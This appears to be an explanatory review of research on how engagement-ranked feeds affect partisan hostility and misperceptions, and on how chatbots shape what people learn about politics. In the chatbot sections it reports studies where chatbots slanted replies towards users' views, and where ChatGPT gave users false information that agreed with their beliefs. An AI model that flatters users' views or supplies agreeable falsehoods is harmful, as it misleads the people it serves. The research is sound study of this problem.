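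These are reactions in the moment, because the survey appeared just after the place where a hostile post was or would have been. People in the control group of the first experiment had therefore often just scrolled past one. In that experiment, the effect on warmth was larger in these surveys (3.24 degrees) than in the survey the day after.

The later survey detected no effect on emotions, and Piccardi and colleagues take this as a sign that such effects are short-lived. The question may also have been too coarse to detect a small change in mood. Participants reported how often they had felt angry or sad while reading social media over the previous week, rather than how they felt, and chose from five answers ranging from "never" to "all the time".

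A harder problem is that hiding hostile posts also reduced the amount of politics in the feed. If a third of the political posts were hostile, moving nearly all of those out of sight would have cut politics from 32 per cent of the feed to about 25 per cent. People might have warmed to the other party because they had spent a week thinking about it less. To separate the effect of less hostility from that of less politics, researchers would need another group whose feeds lost as many civil political posts. Bail and colleagues had the reverse problem, because their bot added politics as well as opposing views.

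The files accompanying the published version of *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) contain participants' ratings of their own party only from before the experiment. The result therefore covers only the half of affective polarisation that concerns warmth towards opponents, though this half has changed most in the United States.

### Whether calmer feeds cost the platform time

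Piccardi and colleagues reported in their 2024 preprint that the changes made no significant difference to time spent on X, the number of visits or the rate of likes and reposts. But according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the version published in *Science* in November 2025 found that people who saw less hostility spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts in total, though they responded to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw.

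Even the direction of the effect on the rate of likes differs between the two versions. In the preprint, the rate was 4.15 per cent with less hostile content and 4.96 per cent in the control group, a difference that could have been chance. The discrepancy may partly arise because the preprint divided likes by posts that stayed on screen for at least a second, while the published files divide them by all posts viewed. The findings on engagement seem more sensitive to such choices than the findings on warmth, which barely changed between versions.

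Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that platforms have a powerful incentive not to reduce polarisation. But in the preprint, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, and hostile political posts drew no more than the other political ones. If that holds, X gains from showing people politics, and they see hostile posts as a side effect. A company might then keep most of the engagement by replacing hostile political posts with civil ones, but this experiment did not test that.

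### A week in the summer of 2024

The participants were not typical X users. They had to use Chrome or Edge on a computer, which excluded anyone who reads X only in the phone app, and agree to install an extension that changed their feed in return for $20. The team also turned away the 27 per cent of applicants whose feeds were less than 5 per cent political. This makes sense for testing whether hostile posts have an effect, but the average effect across all users would be smaller, because people who see hardly any politics have few hostile posts to remove from their feeds.

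Two-thirds of the participants who finished were Democrats. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) describes the effect as bipartisan, and the researchers found no significant difference between the parties. But the 425 Republicans were spread over four groups of about a hundred each, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

Survey answers about opponents can be biased if participants guess what the researcher wants and give it. That is unlikely here, because 74 per cent said the extension had made no difference to their experience on X, and most of the others guessed at changes that had not happened.

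The team recruited participants between 7 July and 14 August 2024, a period that included the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Walter Quattrociocchi, who called the study strong, warned that such conditions heighten emotional sensitivity, so the size of the effect may differ in calmer periods. X has also replaced its ranking system since then, which may have changed the share of hostile posts in its feed.

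Nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted, because the final survey came one day after the changes ended. Piccardi and colleagues reply that a platform that adopted such a ranking would apply it all the time. That answers the worry that the effect fades once the ranking stops, but people might still get used to a calmer feed and return to their old feelings while the ranking is running. Stray and colleagues' six-month trial on three platforms is a better test of that possibility, and it found a smaller change. Gayo Avello adds that any effect on voting or other political participation is unknown.

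### Why the Facebook experiments found nothing

The outside experts disagree about what the X result means for the Meta project. Gayo Avello thinks it directly challenges the finding by Guess and colleagues that a chronological feed did not change polarisation. Quattrociocchi thinks it helps to explain that finding, because earlier experiments changed which political side people saw, while the X experiment targeted animosity.

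Sample size cannot explain the difference, because the Facebook experiment was large enough to detect an effect about half the size of the one found on X.

The Facebook result is a problem for the hostility explanation, because the chronological feed contained only about half as much uncivil content as the ranked one, yet users' feelings did not become warmer. One possible explanation is that incivility differs from hostility as Piccardi and colleagues define it. Their definition covers a polite post that proposes jailing the opposition, but not a foul-mouthed complaint about a referee. The chronological feed also contained more political and untrustworthy content, which may have offset any benefit. The researchers told Stanford University that interventions of this sort were rather blunt instruments, which seems fair.

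Quattrociocchi's reading is more convincing for these reasons, although the studies also differ in platform, year and participants, and no one has run the same experiment on both sites. *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, by Beckwith, quotes a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who caution that what is true of Facebook may not be true of TikTok, and that findings about Twitter four years ago may not apply to X today. Their caution also applies to the Meta project, which Tucker co-led.

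None of this shows how much of people's dislike comes from engagement-based ranking, because Piccardi and colleagues compared X's ranked feed only with altered versions of itself, not with an unranked feed. Other studies provide some of the missing evidence. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed in 2023 left readers angrier (by 0.27 SD) and slightly warmer towards their own side (by 0.08 SD). But when Gauthier and colleagues switched the ranking on or off that same year, they detected no change in affective polarisation.

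The likely reason is that ranking adds only some of the hostility in a feed. In Morosini and colleagues' audit of X, posts that set groups against each other were 32 per cent more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Undoing that increase would remove about a quarter of such posts, whereas the extension hid nine-tenths of hostile posts. If warmth rises in proportion to the hostility removed, switching off the ranking would warm feelings by around 0.6 degrees, too little for an experiment the size of Gauthier and colleagues' to detect. The experiment that added hostile posts suggests a bigger effect, since a 23 per cent increase in them cooled feelings by over 2 degrees, but those posts were among the worst on X.

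## How feeds distort what groups believe about each other

Hostile posts can mislead people as well as anger them. A Democrat who reads ten furious posts by Republicans may decide that most Republicans are furious, although the ten people who wrote them are unusual. Misjudging another group's norms in this way can affect behaviour, because someone who thinks the other party would welcome violence may become more willing to accept it from their own party.

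### How 3 per cent can look like a third

A few people write most of the hostile material online. In *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2023), Kumar, Hancock and colleagues tracked accounts that had posted toxic comments. These accounts made up about 3 per cent of active users but wrote about a third of all comments on the site, though most of those comments were presumably harmless.

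Suppose a party has 1,000 supporters on a platform, 30 of whom (3 per cent) are hostile to the other side. Each hostile supporter writes eight hostile posts a day, and each of the other 970 writes one civil post. Of the day's 1,210 posts, 240 are hostile, or about 20 per cent, and a chronological feed would show roughly that share. Now suppose that engagement-based ranking, which rewards posts that people reply to, shows each hostile post twice as often as a civil one. Hostile posts then make up about a third of what a reader sees, which could lead the reader to overestimate how many of the party's supporters are hostile.

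If she assumes that the posters are typical supporters, she will conclude that a third of the party is hostile, which is 30 percentage points too high. Ranking causes 13 points of the error. The other 17 would remain if the platform switched ranking off, because hostile supporters post more. She could correct for this by thinking about the supporters who rarely or never post, but nothing in her feed reminds her of them.

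Readers also misjudge how outraged people are when they write individual posts. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote a post, then asked other people to judge that outrage from the text. Readers thought the writers were more outraged than they had reported, especially readers who spent more time on social media learning about politics. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate how outraged the whole group was and how much it disliked its opponents.

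### How wrong partisans are about each other

More in Common, a non-profit group that studies polarisation, surveyed about 2,100 Americans after the 2018 midterm elections for *The Perception Gap* (2019). Democrats and Republicans thought that about 55 per cent of their opponents held extreme views, when only about 30 per cent did. For example, Democrats guessed that around half of Republicans would agree that properly controlled immigration can be good for America, but about 85 per cent agreed.

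The errors are larger for political violence. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) found that partisans overestimated their opponents' support for violence by 245 to 442 per cent. Telling people the real figures reduced their own support for violence by 34 per cent, which is good evidence that the misperception contributes to that support.

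People overestimate small percentages of almost anything, including the population share of small minorities, so some of this error is not political. They would probably overestimate how common a rare view is among their opponents even if they had never seen a feed.

The link with media use is also hard to interpret. In More in Common's survey, people who followed the news most of the time were almost three times as inaccurate as those who followed it now and then. People who posted about politics on social media had an average error of 29 points, compared with 18 for those who did not. The media may have misled them, or people who already think badly of their opponents may follow politics more closely. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change what people see.

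### Three feeds on Bluesky

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) tested redesigned feed algorithms on Bluesky, a social network similar to X that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Participants had to log in twice a day and answer a weekly survey.

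The control group had a chronological feed. A second group had an engagement-based feed, which took the posts with the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week, then picked those most similar to posts the user had engaged with before.

The researchers called the remaining group's feed "diversified extremity". It started with the same popular posts and treated non-political ones the same way, but ranked political posts differently. It moved a political post down if it was rated as likely to be toxic by Google's Perspective API, a tool for rating comments, and up if it was rated as constructive. It also moved down posts by "superposters", users who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, roughly the most active 1 per cent.

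These adjustments were small in the pilot version, which multiplied the logarithm of a post's likes by 0.965 if the post was purely toxic and by 1.02 if it was purely constructive, so a toxic post with 1,000 likes would have tied with a constructive one with about 690.

The feed penalised toxic posts directly, so the drop in toxic posts mainly confirms that it worked as its designers intended. A referee made a similar point in the peer reviews published with the study, arguing that a feed designed to reduce toxicity would almost automatically show fewer toxic posts. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), William Brady describes the feed as reducing the influence of extreme users without any top-down decision about content. That is true of political leaning, since the feed did not favour either party, but not of toxicity.

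### What the feeds showed

The engagement feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80 per cent more afterwards, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Popularity across the network seems to have brought in more toxic posts than users' own tastes did. Toxic posts peaked at 15.8 per cent of posts from accounts that users did not follow and 10 per cent of posts from accounts they did follow.

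The redesigned feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. But it contained slightly less constructive content, which it was supposed to promote. When a referee asked why, Brady and colleagues found two likely reasons. About a tenth of the posts that the classifier labelled constructive also expressed outrage, so the engagement feed had been boosting them. Superposters also wrote more constructive and more toxic posts than other people did, so moving their posts down removed some of both.

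### What the participants came to believe

People with the engagement feed thought there was more animosity between the parties than people with the chronological feed did, particularly after the election. This supports the idea that ranking affects what partisans believe about each other. However, the researchers compared the groups' answers only with one another, not with a measure of how much partisans actually disliked each other, so the result does not show how accurate either group's beliefs were.

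The researchers had collected about 20 million Bluesky posts, so they could check participants' guesses about how common toxic posts were. According to Kellogg Insight, 6 per cent of posts were toxic. Before the election, participants with the chronological feed overestimated this share by about 33 percentage points. Bluesky's engagement ranking cannot explain this error, because their feed did not use it. Some of the gap may exist because participants considered posts toxic that the classifier did not, even though the researchers gave them the classifier's definition.

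Engagement-feed users' guesses were 3.75 points lower before the election, although the feed was expected to make the overestimate worse. There was no clear difference after the election. The study's supplement describes a similar result, for an average of several kinds of content, as a loss of accuracy. But positive numbers in its tables are overestimates, and the engagement feed made them smaller.

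This is a problem for the simple account in which readers count what they see and assume it is typical. One possible explanation is that the engagement feed felt less political than it was. Among political and social posts, the most common hashtags in the engagement feed came mainly from Bluesky's art and book communities, while those in the chronological feed were more political.

The acceptability results were also unexpected. Participants rated how appropriate other Bluesky users would find it to post toxic political content, on a scale from −50 to 50. Ratings in the engagement group were about 5 points lower than in the chronological group, both before and after the election, although the researchers had predicted that people who saw more toxic posts would think others were more tolerant of them. Northwestern University's announcement quotes Brady as saying the opposite, but the figures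 in the supplement and his own explanation in Kellogg Insight both indicate that users in the engagement group thought others were less tolerant than they really were.

Brady suggests that toxic posts often draw angry replies, which readers take as a sign that the community disapproves. The engagement feed also seems to have lowered participants' own acceptance of toxic posts by about 4 points, so they may have assumed that others shared their distaste. Before the study began, a referee warned that a feed could change both what people accept and what they think others accept, which makes it harder to tell who is mistaken.

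The errors were small. Before the election, people with the chronological feed overestimated others' tolerance of toxic posts by about 2 points, and people with the engagement feed underestimated it by about 3. Those with the redesigned feed were almost exactly right. But they were more accurate than the engagement group because they thought others were more tolerant, and it is not obvious that this belief would make anyone behave better.

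### What did not change, and how sure the researchers can be

The feeds had no detectable effect on participants' views on abortion, immigration, guns, the environment, taxes or healthcare. On a 0-to-100 measure of how extreme their views were, the engagement and chronological groups differed by less than half a point before the election (95 per cent confidence interval −0.8 to 1.8). This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect on issue attitudes within two months.

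The evidence on behaviour is much weaker. The researchers concluded that the feeds did not change how often people liked, shared or wrote hostile or political posts. But participants rarely did any of these things, so the estimates are rough. Brady and colleagues told a referee that, for most kinds of content, they could rule out decreases of more than about 50 to 70 per cent and increases of more than about 100 to 175 per cent, so some kinds of engagement could have doubled without the study detecting it.

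Before the study started, referees questioned whether its sample was large enough. One pointed out that the smallest effect on attitudes the study could detect was about 0.10 SD, and that similar experiments had usually found smaller ones. The researchers responded by making perceived animosity a main outcome and treating participants' own dislike of the other party as exploratory. This was sensible, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about affective polarisation itself.

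Another objection concerned dropout. Of the 1,834 people who used the feeds, 1,475 took part for long enough to be included. The researchers had planned to require 75 per cent participation but, with the journal's approval, lowered this to 63 per cent to keep more people in the sample. Dropout ranged from 17.2 per cent with the redesigned feed to 21.8 per cent with the chronological one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main results held when the researchers relaxed the requirement further.

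A referee also questioned the decision not to correct for the number of planned tests. The 5-point difference in perceived tolerance before the election is unlikely to be a false positive, because a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Weaker results, such as some of the comparisons between the redesigned feed and the engagement feed, deserve more caution.

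Bluesky's users lean left, and its population changed greatly during the study as many people left X. Results from a more politically mixed platform might differ. On three larger platforms, Stray and colleagues' rankings did not measurably change beliefs about whether opponents supported violence.

### How likes teach people what to write

The few people who write most of the hostile posts may also change what they write based on how many likes their posts get. If a cruel joke gets 500 likes and a careful argument gets three, a politician's staff will notice and may post more cruel jokes.

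In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. They found that people who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. The effect was small. For someone who usually got five likes or shares per tweet and got ten for an outraged one, the model predicted 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day.

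Tweets alone cannot show that likes caused the change, since a shocking news story could increase both outrage and likes for several days. So the researchers also ran experiments in which 240 people chose which posts to share on a mock social network. Participants learned to choose outraged posts when these earned more likes. On Twitter, people in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage but responded less to feedback, perhaps because they had already formed the habit. Likes may therefore increase expressed outrage more among moderate people than among extreme ones.

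Posters also want to be seen, and ranking determines how many people see them. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023 to see which accounts gained from the ranking. Accounts that posted more agitating content gained visibility, as did those that Elon Musk replied to or retweeted. In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. The New York Times, the Associated Press, CNN and the BBC were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but none was in the top ten for the ranked feeds.

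Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones, whatever the participant's own politics. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for posting style, verification and attention from Musk. This suggests that the ranking rewarded agitation, and that right-leaning accounts happened to post more of it or to attract Musk's attention. The analysis is observational, so other differences between the accounts could also be responsible. Still, a user who saw these figures would conclude that agitation brings attention, and X later gave some users a further reason to seek attention by paying them.

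### Ranking as a selection environment

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that researchers have focused too much on whether a ranked feed persuades its reader. Clementson calls ranking a "selection environment" because it rewards some messages, lets posters learn which ones spread and gradually changes what is available for everyone to read.

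As in natural selection, the posts in a feed can become angrier overall without any person becoming angrier. Suppose half of a party's local politicians write angry posts and half write dull ones. If the angry writers gain followers while the dull ones give up and close their accounts, nearly all the remaining posts will be angry within a few years, although no politician has changed style. Something similar may happen among ordinary users. Brady told Kellogg Insight that many people do not express their opinions online, partly because they have seen the hostility there and fear being attacked.

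Clementson's argument could explain how ranking does serious damage even though experiments find little effect on individual readers. Participants with a chronological feed still read posts by people who have learned what ranked feeds promote. Some European parties, for example, said they posted more attacks after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018.

The argument is also difficult to disprove with existing evidence, because it could be true even if studies find no effect on readers. A fair test would follow what the same accounts write before and after a platform changes its ranking for everyone, ideally in some countries and not others. The Bluesky study could not test the argument this way because it changed only its participants' feeds.

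### A simulated network that divided itself

Changing the ranking may not be enough if people divide themselves anyway. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created a network of 500 simulated users, each controlled by the language model GPT-4o-mini. They gave each user a biography based on a real respondent to the American National Election Studies, with an age, income, religion, party and interests. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could post about a news story, repost someone else's post or follow another user.

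The simulated users mostly followed people from their own party. On a scale from −1 (people follow only their own side) to 1 (people follow only the other side), the network averaged −0.84, which means that about eight in every 100 follows crossed party lines. A tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of the followers. More partisan users attracted slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11), but in one of the five runs the correlation was close to zero.

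This basic version still used some engagement ranking. Each user saw ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers, and the software favoured strangers' posts that had attracted many reposts. A version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order gives better evidence that division can arise without such ranking. In that version, the most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203, but users still followed their own party almost as exclusively as before, and the link between being partisan and being popular grew stronger.

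The researchers tried other changes, such as showing more posts from the other party or hiding biographies and follower counts, and none came close to ending the division. The largest improvement came from promoting posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning, which raised the share of follows across party lines from about 8% to 13%. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problem lies in how networks grow. People repost what provokes them, their followers discover the post's author, and some follow the author too, which determines what they see next.

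How far this applies to real people depends on whether a language model behaves like them. Given a biography that calls someone a Republican, the model may follow other Republicans because party is the most informative word in the prompt, whereas a real Republican might follow a Democrat who posts good fishing tips. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested a related problem by asking ChatGPT to answer feeling-thermometer questions as respondents to the same election survey. On average, its answers were close to the real ones, but they varied too little from person to person and changed with small differences in the prompt's wording. A simulation with too few unusual people could easily exaggerate how neatly a network splits.

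Larooij and Törnberg got similar results with two other language models, so the pattern is not specific to GPT-4o-mini. But all three models were trained on much the same kind of text, including many descriptions of partisan behaviour, so they may share a bias. Törnberg acknowledged "all kind of biases and limitations" in remarks to Ars Technica, which Tangermann (2025) quotes in *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot*. He still considers the method more plausible than older simulations, whose users followed a few fixed rules.

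Facebook data from 2014 support part of the result, since friends shared much less news from the other side than users in general did, before any ranking. The simulation's finding about extreme users is weaker, because it rests on small correlations between simulated people. Larooij and Törnberg also didn't measure what their simulated users believed about the other party, so the simulation shows how a network could come to give people a skewed sample of their opponents, but not whether that sample would mislead them.

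## How asking a chatbot narrows or widens what people learn

A feed shows people politics whether or not they look for it, but a chatbot user usually has to ask about it. Estimates of how many Americans asked chatbots about politics in 2026 range from 8 per cent of adults to more than 40 per cent, mainly because pollsters asked different questions.

The low figure comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, 8 per cent said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. The high figure comes from Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), in which about 56 per cent of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, leaving about 44 per cent who did so at least occasionally. Verasight's question was broader and would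 cover someone who once asked ChatGPT what a tariff is, which Pew's would not.

Estimates of how many people get news from chatbots also depend on how often they must do so to be counted. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports an August survey in which 3 per cent of adults often got news from chatbots, 12 per cent sometimes and 20 per cent rarely. The total is 15 per cent, or 35 per cent if "rarely" counts. The range is even wider in the Gallup poll covered in Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026), where 7 per cent relied on AI for news a great deal or a fair amount, but only 57 per cent said they did not use it for news at all.

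The 44 per cent looks high, since Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that only about four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information on any subject. In a poll described in anchorchange's *voters are using ai to fact check*, only 9 per cent of voters said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. Probably about 7 to 15 per cent of adults regularly use chatbots for news or politics, and a larger group have tried it. Use for news is growing, as Haner's 15 per cent was up from 9 per cent in 2025.

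Among the 8 per cent of US adults who used chatbots for election information, 76 per cent wanted candidates' positions, 71 per cent wanted to check something they had heard elsewhere and 40 per cent wanted suggestions about how to decide whom to vote for, according to FingerLakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). The last group is about 3 per cent of all US adults.

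Many more people read AI answers in search results, without going to a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of US adults say they see these summaries at least sometimes.

What people learn from a chatbot depends on how they word the question, which sources the chatbot finds and how it combines them into one answer. It also depends on which chatbot they ask and whether they check the answer.

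### Wording the question

One participant in Sharma and colleagues' experiments typed "Tell me about the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities" into a chatbot. Sanctuary cities limit how much they help the federal government enforce immigration law. A one-sided reply might explain that immigrants who do not fear deportation are more willing to report crimes, and that local police have more time for local problems. That reply could be entirely accurate and still leave out all the opposing arguments.

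A balanced reply to the same question would give those two arguments and then add the main objections. For example, opponents argue that jails may release people whom immigration officers wanted to detain, and that a city should not choose which national laws to help enforce. The reply might also describe what researchers have found about crime in these cities. This would irritate someone who was preparing one side of a debate and wanted only the arguments in favour.

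A one-sided question can produce a one-sided answer even when the chatbot draws on a balanced set of sources. The chatbot in this experiment retrieved passages close in meaning to the question, so a question about benefits tended to bring up passages about benefits. A chatbot inclined to agree with its users may make the answer even more one-sided.

Sharma and colleagues asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or student loan forgiveness, and then write a short essay. They randomly gave 40 people a conventional list of links, 38 a chatbot and 37 a chatbot that cited its sources. Everyone had to enter at least three queries. They took the percentage of each person's queries that leaned towards that person's existing view and subtracted the percentage that leaned against it. They scored the essays' sentences the same way.

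For another experiment, they recruited 148 more people and gave each a chatbot that leaned either towards or against their view. These chatbots searched only neutral documents and documents from the chosen side, and were instructed to slant their replies. The researchers compared these people with the 75 who had used the neutral chatbots. Citing sources had made no difference to how one-sided people's questions were, so the table combines the versions with and without citations.

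| Search tool | People | Tilt of queries (percentage points) | Tilt of essay (percentage points) | Extra agreement with friendly article | Shift towards own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of links | 40 | 1 | 35 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Neutral chatbot | 75 | 16 | 35 | 1.84 | 0.00 |
| Chatbot leaning towards the user's view | 73 | 43 | 52 | 2.44 | 0.27 |
| Chatbot leaning against the user's view | 75 | 12 | 16 | 1.51 | 0.08 |

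After the search, participants read one new article that supported their view and one that opposed it. The fifth column shows how much more they agreed with the supporting article, on a five-point scale. The last column shows how far their opinion moved, on a six-point scale.

People entered three or four queries each, so the difference between the list and the neutral chatbot is roughly one extra question favouring their own view for every two people. That is 0.76 SD for the chatbot without citations and 0.60 SD for the one with them. This comparison leaves out article choice, which was open to people with the list but mostly not to chatbot users. People with the list opened an average of 4.5 articles that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it, so some of their selection happened in their clicks instead of their queries.

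The neutral chatbot did not make people's opinions more extreme or their essays more one-sided, but it left them with a stronger preference for the article that agreed with them. This is a concern if they go on reading, though the size of the effect is uncertain because each of the original groups had about 40 people.

The chatbot that leaned towards the user had a bigger effect. People asked it far more one-sided questions, perhaps because its replies encouraged them, and each such question led to another reply that favoured their view. Their opinions also moved slightly further in the direction they already leaned, although the difference from the neutral chatbot fell just short of statistical significance. They hardly noticed the slant. Their ratings of the chatbot's bias did not differ reliably from those of people using the neutral one, whereas people whose chatbot leaned against them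 did notice.

A chatbot can also widen what people take in. Participants whose chatbot disagreed with them asked similar kinds of questions to those using a neutral chatbot, but wrote less one-sided essays, with a tilt of 16 points compared with 35 for the neutral group. The difference was borderline significant.

These chatbots used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and could search only a small library. Today's models search the open web and may handle loaded questions differently, so the figures for slanted replies could be out of date. Users' habit of wording questions to suit their own views is less likely to have changed. Another weakness is that people were not assigned to the neutral or slanted chatbots purely at random, because those with the neutral one came from the earlier experiment.

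In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found that people tend to choose search terms that reflect what they already believe. They found this across 21 studies, on subjects that included caffeine, nuclear energy and crime rates. Someone who suspects that caffeine is unhealthy tends to search for its risks, while someone who thinks it is healthy searches for its benefits. Both get results that match their search terms, so neither has much reason to change their mind.

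Leung and Urminsky built a search engine and a chatbot that gave broader answers even to narrow questions. People who received the broader answers changed their beliefs more. Encouraging people to take their own one-sided searching into account was much less effective, which suggests that changing the software works better.

This is consistent with Sharma and colleagues finding no opinion change with their neutral chatbot. Their library was balanced, but the passages behind each reply still depended on the question, whereas Leung and Urminsky deliberately broadened the replies. Few people's views on caffeine are tied to party loyalty, so a broad answer about coffee may also change more minds than an equally broad one about universal health care.

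### Finding sources and composing one answer

Even a neutral question can get different answers from different products. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, to compare four main systems: GPT-4o-mini without web search, the same model with web search, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and Google's ordinary list of links. The paper also tests Perplexity's search with a Grok model and reports that the results reinforced its main findings.

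GPT-4o-mini with search typically cited three sources and Google's AI Overviews about seven, while Google's first page listed nine or ten links. Huang and colleagues also compared the 100 websites that each system cited most. AI Overviews and Google's links had about 81 of these sites in common (68 per cent of all the different sites on the two lists), while GPT-4o-mini and Google's links shared only about 40 (25 per cent).

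| Share of citations (%) | GPT-4o-mini with search | Google AI Overviews | Google links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and forums | 0.1 | 8.5 | 13.4 |
| Encyclopedias and reference works | 27.3 | about 10 | about 10 |
| News outlets | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

A person who switches from Google's links to a chatbot like this one would see a larger share of reference works and news outlets among the cited sources, and almost no social media. For politics, that could be an improvement, because a small, unusually hostile group produces much of what appears on social media. It could also remove the views of ordinary people whom journalists and encyclopedia editors overlook.

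The software selects from its sources again when it writes the answer. Huang and colleagues split the answers to 1,100 queries into individual factual statements and used another language model to estimate how well each cited source supported them. Social media and forum posts contributed 22 percentage points less to Google's summaries than the average source cited alongside them, sources with a negative tone contributed 14 points less, and Wikipedia contributed 5 points more. A list of links under a summary can therefore make the answer look more varied than it is. These figures don't show that the summaries were unfair, because a source that contributed little may have been repetitive or irrelevant.

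Huang and colleagues also found that answers based on web searches contained fewer cautious words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5 per cent of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5 per cent with search and 1 per cent in Google's summaries. Words of certainty, such as "always" and "never", also became rarer, though by a smaller proportion, falling from 1 per cent to 0.7 and 0.5 per cent. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it describes search as cutting caution while preserving confidence.

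The summaries were also compared with answers a model gave from memory, where there is good reason to hedge, and not with the pages they cite. The summaries may be worded more confidently than those pages, but this comparison cannot show that.

Huang and colleagues use "answer bubble" to describe differences between systems, whereas "filter bubble" refers to differences in what each user is shown. They did not measure political slant, the effects of personalisation or what readers came to believe. Their queries date from around 2018 and are mostly factual, so the audit gives no direct evidence about how these systems answer loaded political questions.

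### Deciding whether to check

Readers could correct for some of this by opening the sources, but few do. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed browsing from March 2025 and found that people followed fewer links when an AI summary appeared. Huang and colleagues, citing this research, report that people clicked about half as often as in searches without a summary, and that they clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits. Some people may have needed only a simple fact, such as the date of an election, so not clicking doesn't always mean that they trusted the summary too much.

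Narrowing matters more when a chatbot's answer is false and agrees with what the user already believes. In *The chat-chamber effect*, named for this problem, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) found that ChatGPT gave people false information that agreed with their views, and that people accepted it without checking. This damages shared understanding more than ordinary selective exposure does, because an invented answer may contain false claims that appear nowhere else, while a one-sided answer leaves out facts the user could find elsewhere. To show that people accepted the answers because they were agreeable, though, researchers would also need to know how often people accept false answers that contradict their views.

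In Haner's survey, 57 per cent of those who ever got news from chatbots said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. They could report only the errors they recognised, and people have less reason to look for errors in an answer that fits what they already believe.

Many users also rely on the chatbot itself to check claims, as 71 per cent of those seeking election information did. In the poll that anchorchange described, 43 per cent of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, named fact-checking as a purpose. Checking claims this way can work well if the chatbot finds independent evidence, but if it repeats the original mistake, the user may become more confident in something false.

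### Choosing a chatbot

A user who dislikes one chatbot's answers can switch to another. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested what happens when people use fact-checking chatbots that share or oppose their politics. They built both chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning ideology, and the other did the same for the right. Participants saw examples of each chatbot's outlets, such as the Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but were not told that the chatbots had a political leaning.

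In one study, 412 Americans rated how much they trusted eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then questioned one chatbot about four headlines and a second chatbot about the other four, and rated each headline again. In another study, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight. Half the headlines were false.

Most people with a clear political leaning chose the chatbot closer to their own politics. Among liberals, 89 per cent chose the left-leaning one, as did 75 per cent of moderates, while 64 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. But more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot, and there was no neutral option. People may have picked the outlets they thought more reliable or had heard of, so the choice doesn't prove that they wanted agreement.

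A chatbot's political leaning made little difference to whether people accepted its verdict on a headline. When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in the headline rose by 0.93 points among people who used both chatbots and by 1.09 among those who chose one. When it correctly rejected a false headline, trust fell by 0.78 points in the first group and 0.85 in the second. Among people who used both, a chatbot they saw as politically distant was less persuasive than a more moderate one when it confirmed a true headline that did not suit their side. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines.

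This suggests that people can learn from a source whose politics they do not share. But the chatbots' errors also misled them. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point, roughly as much as a correct confirmation raised it. When a chatbot wrongly confirmed a false headline, trust in that headline rose by 0.45 points in one study and 0.27 in the other.

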